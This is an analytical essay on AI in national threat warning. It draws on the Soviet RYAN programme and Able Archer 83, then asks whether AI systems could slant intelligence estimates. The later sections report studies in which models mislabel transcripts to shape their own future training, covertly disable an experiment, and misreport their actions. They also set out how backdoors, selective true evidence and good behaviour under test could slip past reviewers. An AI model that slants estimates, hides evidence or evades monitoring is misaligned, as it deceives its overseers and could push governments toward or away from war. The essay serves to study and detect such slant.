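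Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying on 20 November that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reports that this agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. It is therefore unclear what its exact terms are or whether China would describe them the same way. The agreement seems to go further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered human control over nuclear weapons.

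A rule that people must take part in military decisions is worth having, but it would not block any of the routes from estimate to action, because in each of them a human leader reads an assessment and gives the order. A channel for governments to report incidents to each other has a similar gap. It would cover a runaway cyber agent or a drone that crosses a border, but not a forecast that has drifted from 40% to 60%, and the government that holds the forecast may not know that anything is wrong.

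The channel could still help if the two sides used it to ask about each other's movements. A's officials might tell B that B's field hospitals are causing alarm and ask what they are for. B would reply that they are only part of an exercise, but Fearon's argument implies that it would say this whether or not it was true. It would be more useful for B to offer evidence, such as by inviting A's officers to watch the exercise and inspect the trains. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on naval encounters at sea. Such an agreement could include notice of large exercises and of alerts that a warning system has prompted. A government would be reluctant to reveal that its software had raised an alarm, since this might show the other side what triggers it. But it could announce a precaution and its expected duration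 without giving the cause, which would leave the other side's analysts with one less unexplained movement to interpret.

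## Operation RYAN, a computer-aided search for signs of attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union ran Operation RYAN, a large intelligence programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. It used lists of indicators, compulsory reports from officers abroad, and a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and some documents use VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". In the example of A and B, small errors grew because each side reacted to the other's alarm. RYAN makes it possible to check that idea against a real government.

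In late May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent American body, recounts this in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report declassified with cuts in 2015. Andropov made the search for war preparations the KGB's first priority.

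Andropov may not have been as sure as he sounded. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), quotes what he told the head of East Germany's secret police that July. Andropov said the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, and wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. He could have held both views, thinking a first strike possible but unlikely. But KGB officers who heard only that a strike was possible had good reason to look for one.

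### Indicators and compulsory reports

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in London and other NATO capitals a standing order to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. It listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, which included checking stocks at blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. In the United States, officers were to track the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. Miles describes an East German list from November 1984 that adds such signs as unusually full car parks, officials all leaving a dinner abruptly, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

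Without a baseline, most of these signs are weak evidence. A government that had decided on war might well do some of these things, but officials also work late over budgets, and hospitals run blood drives every year. The length of the list made the problem worse, because the final version, which the Soviet Union and its allies settled only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each looked unusual by chance one time in twenty, an ordinary peacetime check would turn up about fifteen warning signs.

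The February order also required a report every two weeks, even from stations that had learned nothing new. According to the board, the KGB had never demanded such "negative" reports before. Moscow estimated that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike, so a war could have begun between one routine report and the next.

None of the London officers who worked mainly on these reports believed that an attack was near. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought their own station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy headquarters. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that stations had to pass on alarming information even if they doubted it.

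Headquarters therefore received signs of war because it had asked for them, and could treat them as a reason to ask again. The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle". Unlike the cycle in the example of A and B, it could run entirely inside one government, whatever NATO did.

### The computer model

The KGB began developing its computer model in the 1970s, before Andropov's speech. The model was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. Its builders assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a falling Soviet score as a warning of war.

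The database contained more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a passage quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The board gives this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
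| 100 | The combined power of the United States, fixed at this value |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's calculated score in 1984 |
| 40 | The danger level, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The report also mentions a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of falling below 40. The surrounding words are blacked out, so readers can't judge where the claim came from. It is also hard to reconcile with the board's findings that the model apparently had no link to military plans and that there was no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, made contingency plans based on the model's results.

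The other figures for the system's scale are only somewhat more reliable. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it had not seen the individual data elements and repeatedly wrote "reportedly". It believed the inputs were factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. East German files confirm that the KGB had a computer project for warning of a nuclear attack, but the numbers are best treated as one American report's account of what its sources said.

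If the account is right, the model had a serious flaw that better data could not have fixed. It measured capability, and its builders had decided in advance what the results would imply about intent. No result could have indicated that the United States was far stronger but had no plan to attack, although that had been true in the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

The score also depended on the weights, so a committee could move the Soviet Union to the danger level just by changing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the country had 30% of American economic power and 60% of American military power. With equal weights, its score would be 45. If the military counted for two-thirds, the score would be 50, and if the economy counted for two-thirds, it would be 40, the danger level.

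The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. Relations were already bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet planners knew that an exercise could hide an attack, because they had used exercises as cover for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

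During the exercise, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The board reported military and intelligence activity that Americans had previously seen only in real crises. It also noted that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. American documents declassified in 2021 describe a Soviet air army beginning to load nuclear warheads onto combat aircraft.

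Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. If the United States had raised it, each side would have had a real alert to react to. The board thought that Perroots and his colleagues "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance". It concluded that the United States might have placed relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned about a real attack, but acknowledged that the depth of this concern was hard to gauge.

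American intelligence had taken a calmer view at the time. A CIA analysis from December 1983 held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Two estimates in 1984 reached much the same conclusion.

Miles thinks the calmer view was right. He used East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records, as well as interviews with former officials, and makes these points:

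- East German officers knew the exercise script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation.
- Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.
- The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mostly with domestic business.
- The alert ended on 9 November, which Miles gives as the day the scenario moved to nuclear weapons.

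Gordievsky is the main source for the story that RYAN set off a panic. He remembered an urgent telegram to KGB stations on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found this telegram in an archive, and KGB officers then serving in Washington did not recall it.

The timing is less clear than it seems, because Miles elsewhere describes the whole period from 7 to 11 November as the part of the exercise that involved nuclear use. Historians have also disagreed about when the exercise began. Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence official, dated it from 2 November, but a letter to the journal *Survival*, reprinted as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), corrected him using a declassified US Air Force report.

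The sceptics have the stronger case on the main question, because it is very hard to believe that Soviet leaders considered starting a nuclear war without leaving a trace in their allies' files, the Politburo's agenda or many candid memoirs. Their case on the air force alerts is weaker. The KGB's archives remain closed, many of the interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and Miles wrote before the 2021 release. He explains the alerts as a signal that Soviet forces were ready. That could account for an alert, but a commander who orders real warheads loaded is probably doing more than signalling. Some commanders may have taken precautions against an attack that their political leaders did not expect.

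### What the computer did and what people did

Miles also argues that RYAN could not have given a warning because its computer system didn't work yet. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about the project were still to come. The project belonged to a research institute, and officials kept calling it a "problem" to be solved until early 1985.

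This seems to contradict the board's account, in which the model was running by the end of the 1970s. The two accounts may concern different software. The board describes a program that scored national power, while the documents Miles cites concern a system for combining indicators of an imminent attack. The scoring program could have been in use while the warning system was still being planned. Neither account shows that a computer raised an alarm during Able Archer, and the only score the board gives is for 1984.

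Fear explains more of what happened. Many Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise attack in 1941, and the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) finds that memories of that attack influenced both RYAN and Moscow's view of the threat. By October 1980, before Reagan's election and the 1981 order, the Soviet navy had cut the time some submarines needed to launch their missiles from four hours to three. Ideology also contributed, since officials who saw capitalist states as aggressive by nature needed little evidence to believe that one was planning a war.

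Politics and poor working methods also contributed. According to the CIA study, the Kremlin exploited the scare at home, and the KGB gave up its usual caution in collecting signs of war. The reporting rules would have produced a stream of alarming messages even without a computer.

The computer most likely made an existing belief look like a measurement. Its estimate that the Soviet Union was falling behind economically was probably right. A leader who already expected the stronger side to attack would have had a number that seemed to confirm his fear, but it contained no new evidence about American intentions.

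A false alarm in 1983 suggests that Soviet officers didn't always defer to machines. On 26 September a satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, dismissed the warning, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles takes this as evidence that the General Staff did not seriously expect an attack.

### The American indicator programme

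The United States and its allies watched the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, in a similar way. American and British analysts began compiling long lists of threatening signs in 1948. From 1954 a National Indications Center with about 30 staff published weekly warning reports. The center failed to warn of the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, partly because its analysts thought the Soviet Union would not repeat its intervention in Hungary.

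Much less is public about the later Warsaw Pact Early Warning Indicator Project. Its best-known document is a 58-page memo from February 1985, of which the government has released only two pages, so outsiders can't tell which indicators the project used or how well it worked. American lists generally gave more attention to military preparations, which are harder than a full car park to mistake for everyday activity.

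But in 1983 the American national list of key warning indicators was for detecting a Soviet attack, and it apparently had no place for evidence that the Soviets feared a Western one. This gap mattered because double agents had revealed that Warsaw Pact services were urgently looking for signs of a Western attack, and the board found that nobody had connected this to the list. The FBI also noted that some double agents had passed on American military material that could be read as a plan to strike first, so the United States may have caused some of RYAN's false alarms.

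The board wanted estimates to stop forcing such evidence into a single conclusion and instead set out each serious explanation, with a rough probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Here the explanations were propaganda, a Kremlin power struggle or real fear. An analyst could have thought real fear the least likely of the three and still advised caution, because provoking a frightened opponent was the most harmful mistake.

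### How far the comparison with AI holds

A modern warning system could repeat several of RYAN's faults. Someone still has to choose what it looks for, and a language model told to find signs of attack will find some. An agency could also require it to report regularly. The London officers knew they were padding their reports, and two of them complained, but an AI agent could fill the same quota every hour without anyone noticing the padding or objecting to it. A score of 45 out of 100 would look as objective now as it did to the engineers in the Politburo.

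A language model can do more with a piece of evidence than the KGB's model, which, as far as anyone knows, applied fixed weights to the data its staff entered. A language model can consider innocent explanations and search for facts that don't fit an attack. During Able Archer, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, spent two days in Bonn, where she met the West German chancellor. The February 1983 order listed nuclear consultations within NATO as a probable stage of preparation for war, so an officer following it could have reported her trip as a warning sign. A language model could point out that allied leaders meet often, check how long ago the visit was arranged, and find that she also kept appointments in London with Canada's prime minister and an American official.

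An AI system would do this reliably only if its instructions and sources allowed it to. Rupp's report from inside NATO was among the best evidence that no attack was coming, but a list of attack indicators doesn't cover evidence of that kind. An agency could test its own system on the records of November 1983, with names and dates disguised, once with the KGB's instructions and once with a neutral question.

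## An AI system that slants assessments for its own ends

The KGB officers who padded their reports in the 1980s were giving headquarters what it had asked for, but an AI system could slant an assessment for a reason nobody in the agency knows about. Someone might have built in a loyalty to another party, or the system might have picked up an aim of its own in training. "Aim" here means only that the system's answers consistently push events towards some outcome, whether or not the system feels anything.

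### Four sources of slant

| Source | What the slant depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The evidence and its wording | The model treats any call-up as hostile because it learned from histories of wars |
| A customer's wishes | Who is asking | It finds more signs of attack for a minister who expects one |
| Hidden loyalty | Whose interests are at stake | It plays down B's build-up because someone working for B trained it to |
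| Acquired aims | What the reader will do with the answer | It plays down any build-up that might lead A to mobilise |

An agency can check a model for error by testing it on matched reports, and for flattery by asking a question again in neutral words. Hidden loyalties and acquired aims are harder to find because they may affect an answer only when the stakes are high, which is rare.

A developer's employee or a foreign intelligence service could build a loyalty into a model during training. The model would behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a question about B's army in October. Engineers call this a backdoor. Planting false articles on the web changes the information a model has about B, whereas a model with a backdoor could have accurate information and still leave it out of an assessment.

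An AI system can acquire aims of its own without anyone intending it to, because training rewards behaviour and several different aims can produce the same behaviour. If a developer rewards a model for refusing to help with violence, the model may learn to decline such requests, or it may learn to prevent violence by whatever means it has. In an intelligence agency, those means include the wording of an estimate.

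### The argument and its premises

The argument that such a system could push a government towards war, or leave it unprepared for one, has four premises:

1. The system has a hidden loyalty or an aim its users did not intend.
2. Rivalry, war or calm between states would serve that loyalty or aim.
3. The system can shift estimates without anyone noticing.
4. Leaders act on the shifted estimates.

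The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen. But they probably aren't independent, since a system that can hide a slant from reviewers may also be able to hide its aims from its testers.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists "decision sabotage within major governments" among eight ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic believes that, apart from use inside AI companies, governments account for most of the risk.

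No case of a misaligned system slanting a national estimate appears to be public. This is only mildly reassuring, because no official has said whether any national estimate contains AI-written text, and an agency that caught a model slanting one would probably classify the discovery.

### Whether current systems have such aims

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of its own actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will build later versions on the same base model, after looking for the cause and training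 it to behave correctly. That training might remove the deception or only the signs of it that testers know to look for.

An AI agent that misreports its own work can easily lead analysts to misjudge a foreign government. If the agent tells A's analyst that it checked B's fuel deliveries when it didn't, the estimate will rely on a check that never happened.

An experiment by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, comes much closer to a slanted estimate. They gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's instructions, such as helping with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The models had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". The right answer was always "non-compliant", and the researchers changed only what they told the models about how they would use the label.

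When researchers told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would help train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When they reversed the consequence, so that a wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some of the written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the AI had refused, considered how the true label would affect future models, and gave the false one. A model might slant an estimate of an adversary's intent in the same way, since somebody will act on that too.

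The percentages don't show how often this would happen in an agency. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. On the same transcripts, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong between about 1% and 14% of the time, but the researchers didn't search as hard for subjects that might influence those models. In 11 of 20 runs of another simulation by the same researchers, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled part of an AI experiment it had objected to. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs.

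A sceptic could accept these examples and still doubt that an AI system would slant assessments for its own ends, because they are scattered reactions to particular situations. To influence a government, a model would have to pursue the same aim for months across thousands of conversations. Anthropic makes this argument about Opus 4.6. It found no coherent goals that would lead the model to sabotage government decisions, and considers this "largely sufficient to rule out risk" because the sabotage would have to be frequent and consistent.

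The argument gives good reason to doubt a long campaign of slanted assessments, but weaker reason to doubt a single slanted estimate in a crisis. A model can give a false answer at a critical moment without a long-term plan. Copies of the model don't need to coordinate either. If the same file and stated purpose set off the same reaction in each copy, every analyst who asks will get an answer slanted the same way.

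The sceptic's argument is also weak against a loyalty that somebody built in on purpose. Anthropic reports no case of an adversary successfully planting such a backdoor, and thinks an attempt would be unlikely to succeed. But it acknowledges that it can't fully rule out a backdoor, partly because it can't test its models realistically without seeing more of how governments use them. The 250 planted documents that made models produce gibberish show that triggers can be easy to plant, though a trigger for subtle disloyalty would be much harder to make.

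### What developers' audits can rule out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had rated it "very low" until it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The system card for those models attributes the change to Anthropic's increased uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating is the developer's judgement of its own product, and it covers only catastrophic harm. A model with a low rating could still habitually shift certain estimates by five points, because an auditor might not consider that catastrophic.

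Some of the evidence behind the rating is encouraging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which uses thousands of simulated scenarios, and that outside evaluators, including the research group METR, tested it before release. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at covert action, than the company believes.

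In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four auditing teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. An agency that rents a commercial model has much the same access as the team that failed.

Agencies also change the models they buy. In its February report, Anthropic warns that even a little further training can significantly alter a model's alignment. If A trains a commercial model on its secret files about B, the developer's audit no longer covers the model A's analysts use, and the developer may not have the clearances to repeat the audit.

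### What a system could gain from rivalry, war or calm

If an AI system is secretly loyal to someone, that party is the obvious beneficiary of its slanted assessments. B's intelligence service might want A's estimates to understate the threat before an attack and overstate it before a negotiation. A third country might want both sides frightened.

It is harder to explain why a system would acquire an aim that war could serve. AI systems depend on data centres, power stations and a supply of new chips, all of which a large war would endanger. This is a strong reason to doubt that a capable system would seek nuclear war.

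A government that fears its rival may buy more AI, connect it to more of its files and spend less time testing it. Anthropic's description of decision sabotage covers a model that influences a government to "further its affordances", meaning the things it is able and allowed to do. A system with that aim could benefit from ten years of hostility short of war. But it would have to recognize how a sentence about B's fuel depots could affect its own permissions several years later, and then keep acting on that. None of the experiments described here has shown a model pursuing such a distant benefit.

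A system averse to war could slant its assessments without such foresight. Suppose the evidence supports a 55% chance that B will attack, and A's leader has said he will mobilise at 50%. The system's training has made it avoid contributing to violence. It works out that an honest answer will lead to mobilisation, which may lead to war, so it reports 40%. This resembles the labelling experiment, where models gave false answers for reasons many people would find sympathetic. It is probably the most likely form of the problem, because developers already train models to avoid harm.

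A calm estimate might prevent a war if B is only afraid, but it removes A's chance to deter B if B wants the border province. The system has in effect decided what B's motive is and chosen A's response, without A's leader knowing there was a choice to make.

Human analysts shade their estimates for good causes too. But an analyst has colleagues working on other drafts, and can dissent openly or resign. If one model drafts for every desk, it will shade all the drafts in the same direction.

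### Persuasion without a false statement

A false sentence is risky for the system because reviewers can compare it with its source. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can influence a decision without making false statements. In its example, a prosecutor who wants a conviction chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants and how the investigation works.

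A's leader, in the judge's place, thinks an attack by B is 30% likely and will mobilise if the chance reaches 50%. Without further information he would never mobilise, but the system's goal is to make him do so. Over 100 such crises, 30 would end in an attack. The system warns in all 30 of those, and also in 30 of the other 70.

chance of attack after a warning = 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%

The leader therefore mobilises after every warning, and so in 60% of crises, although he knows that only 30% end in an attack. The system can't raise that 60% share, because if it warned even slightly more often, the chance of attack after a warning would fall below 50% and he would stop responding.

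The warnings also don't help him. His threshold of 50% means that he considers a false alarm as bad as a miss, and the system replaces the 30 misses he would otherwise suffer in 100 crises with 30 false alarms. A system that warned only of real attacks would have spared him both.

Suppose B moves ammunition forward before every attack and in three-sevenths of its exercises, but sends blood to its field hospitals only before an attack. The system searches A's files for ammunition movements and accurately reports what it finds, but it never searches for blood shipments. A reviewer could check every sentence of the report without finding an error.

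A system averse to war can use the same method in reverse, but it can hide few attacks from a cautious leader. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that he would mobilise at a 2% chance of attack. The system could reassure him in all 70 quiet cases but before only about one or two of the 30 attacks. If it hid more, he would no longer trust the reassurance enough to hold off mobilising.

### Which assumptions fail in an agency

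The model assumes that the leader knows the system's rule for choosing evidence, but A's leader won't know it. If he believes that warnings come only before real attacks, a system could persuade him to mobilise in far more than 60% of crises, at least until he noticed how many ended without an attack. An agency should worry more about this assumption failing than about any of the model's others.

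It also assumes that the persuader commits to a rule before seeing the evidence and can't change it afterwards. People find it hard to make such a promise credible. A language model may come closer, since the tendencies it learns in training stay much the same until someone updates it. But an agent can still decide, after reading the whole file, which true facts to mention.

The prosecutor in the model knows how likely the judge thinks guilt is and how sure the judge must be to convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's starting belief. An AI system might learn a leader's starting belief and threshold for acting from the leader's past decisions, or read them in a planning document.

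The two sides in the original model also start with the same belief. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. Suppose A's leader thinks an attack is 30% likely when the true probability is 10%. The same rule would still convince him, and he would mobilise about 49% of the time. In nearly four-fifths of those cases, no attack would be coming.

Finally, the example favours the persuader by assuming that the judge hears from nobody else and that the prosecutor can design any investigation he likes. But A's leader also hears from generals, allies and other agencies, and the system can search only what A's satellites and agents have collected. A human source who reported that B had sent no blood supplies forward would undo the scheme. These other sources protect the leader less if the same system also summarises what the generals and the other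 agencies read.

### Whether reviewers would notice

Anthropic expects that a model used in government would have a fairly good chance of being caught, through its visible reasoning or through "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". The simulations partly support this. Gemini wrote out its plan to intervene "subtly" before it disabled the experiment, and it admitted what it had done when the project leader questioned it directly.

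Nevertheless, Anthropic counts monitoring as only a weak safeguard in government, because the company can observe so little there. Slanting an assessment also takes less skill than it seems to. A shift of two percentage points can change the official term for a probability, and any reviewer would find either number explainable. A system could escape notice by omitting information instead of inventing it, by slanting many drafts slightly, or by behaving well whenever it appeared to be under test.

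In February 2026, Anthropic gave a moderate rating to one further safeguard, which is that governments adopt new technology slowly and would probably not let a model shape officials' views very much. By April, the CIA was planning to have AI help draft key judgements. Anthropic's report states that evidence of any language model heavily influencing high-stakes decisions in a major government that uses Claude would call its conclusions into doubt. The CIA's plans are a step in that direction, though they don't amount to such evidence.

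### Whether leaders would follow

A slanted estimate, like any other, would matter most to an undecided leader. The system could sway him indirectly by persuading the analysts who advise him.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI's power to persuade, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

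Of the participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

None of the participants was an official deciding on war, and nobody told the AI to appear neutral, which a system secretly slanting an estimate would have to do. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it didn't disappear. Intelligence analysts know their subject far better than a member of the public knows British policy.

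The AI's advantage seems to have come from the length and speed of its replies, which matters more here than the size of the advantage. In the first experiment, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A's leader has some protection because the morning brief is only two paragraphs long, but an analyst who questions a chatbot all day does not, nor does a minister who has started asking it questions himself.

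### Finding deliberate slant

Suppose a system reports a 40% chance of attack whenever the evidence supports 30%. By the usual statistical standards, A would need about 180 resolved crises to have a good chance of detecting the bias, and it may have only one crisis with B a year. The outcomes are also ambiguous, since a warning may have deterred the attack it predicted. A system that understates threats will look right most of the time, because most crises end without an attack.

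A can get answers much faster by having the system forecast small events as well, such as whether B will extend its exercise past Friday or whether the reservists will go home by the end of the month. Several hundred such questions would resolve within a year. A system might answer them all honestly and slant only its forecast of an attack, so A should also check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with each other, which it can do without waiting to see if war breaks out. An attack can't be more likely than a step it requires. If the system puts the chance of attack at 40% but gives only a 15% chance that B will send blood to the front, and B wouldn't attack without doing so, then at least one of those numbers is wrong.

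Another check is to give the same evidence to systems from different developers. A loyalty planted in one company's system is unlikely to exist in another's, and the labelling experiment suggests that models from different developers may not object to the same things. Each system needs the whole file, because one that receives only another's summary will miss whatever the summary left out. Agreement would still be weak evidence, since models share many of their errors, but if one system estimates 20% and another 45%, analysts have a reason to find out which report accounts for the difference.

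An agency could also copy the labelling experiment to test its own system. A's analysts could submit the same file several times with different accounts of what the estimate is for, such as a decision to mobilise, a decision to reopen talks or a historical archive. The probability shouldn't change. If it drops whenever mobilisation is at stake, the system is letting the consequences of the estimate affect its assessment of B. The test won't work if the system recognises that it is being tested.

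Keeping the leader's threshold out of the system's files would be prudent, because a system that doesn't know the threshold can't aim just below it. When Lynch and colleagues removed the sentence about consequences, Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 27.8%. A more exact definition of "non-compliant" reduced it to 6.7% even with the consequence stated, mainly because the model now usually declined to give a label. That is a large improvement for a warning service, because analysts can see a refusal and work on the question themselves.

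Selective evidence is harder to catch than a changed number. A source trail would help if it preserved the original reports and recorded what the system searched for, found and left out. Even then, a reviewer in the ammunition example would notice that the system never looked for blood supplies only if they thought to check for that. A's analysts should therefore write their own list of checks before the system starts, and read a random sample of the reports it didn't use.

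Too much suspicion of the system can also lead a leader to ignore a true warning. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines official reports that are sometimes genuine and sometimes controlled by an interested party, when the reader can't tell which. Suppose A's leader again starts at a 30% chance of attack and mobilises at 50%. He believes that a sound system warns when, and only when, B is about to attack, and that a corrupted one always warns. If he puts the chance of corruption above three-sevenths, or about 43%, a warning no longer brings him to 50%, and he will ignore it even when the system is sound and B is about to attack. B could bring this about by convincing him that it had corrupted the system, even if it hadn't.
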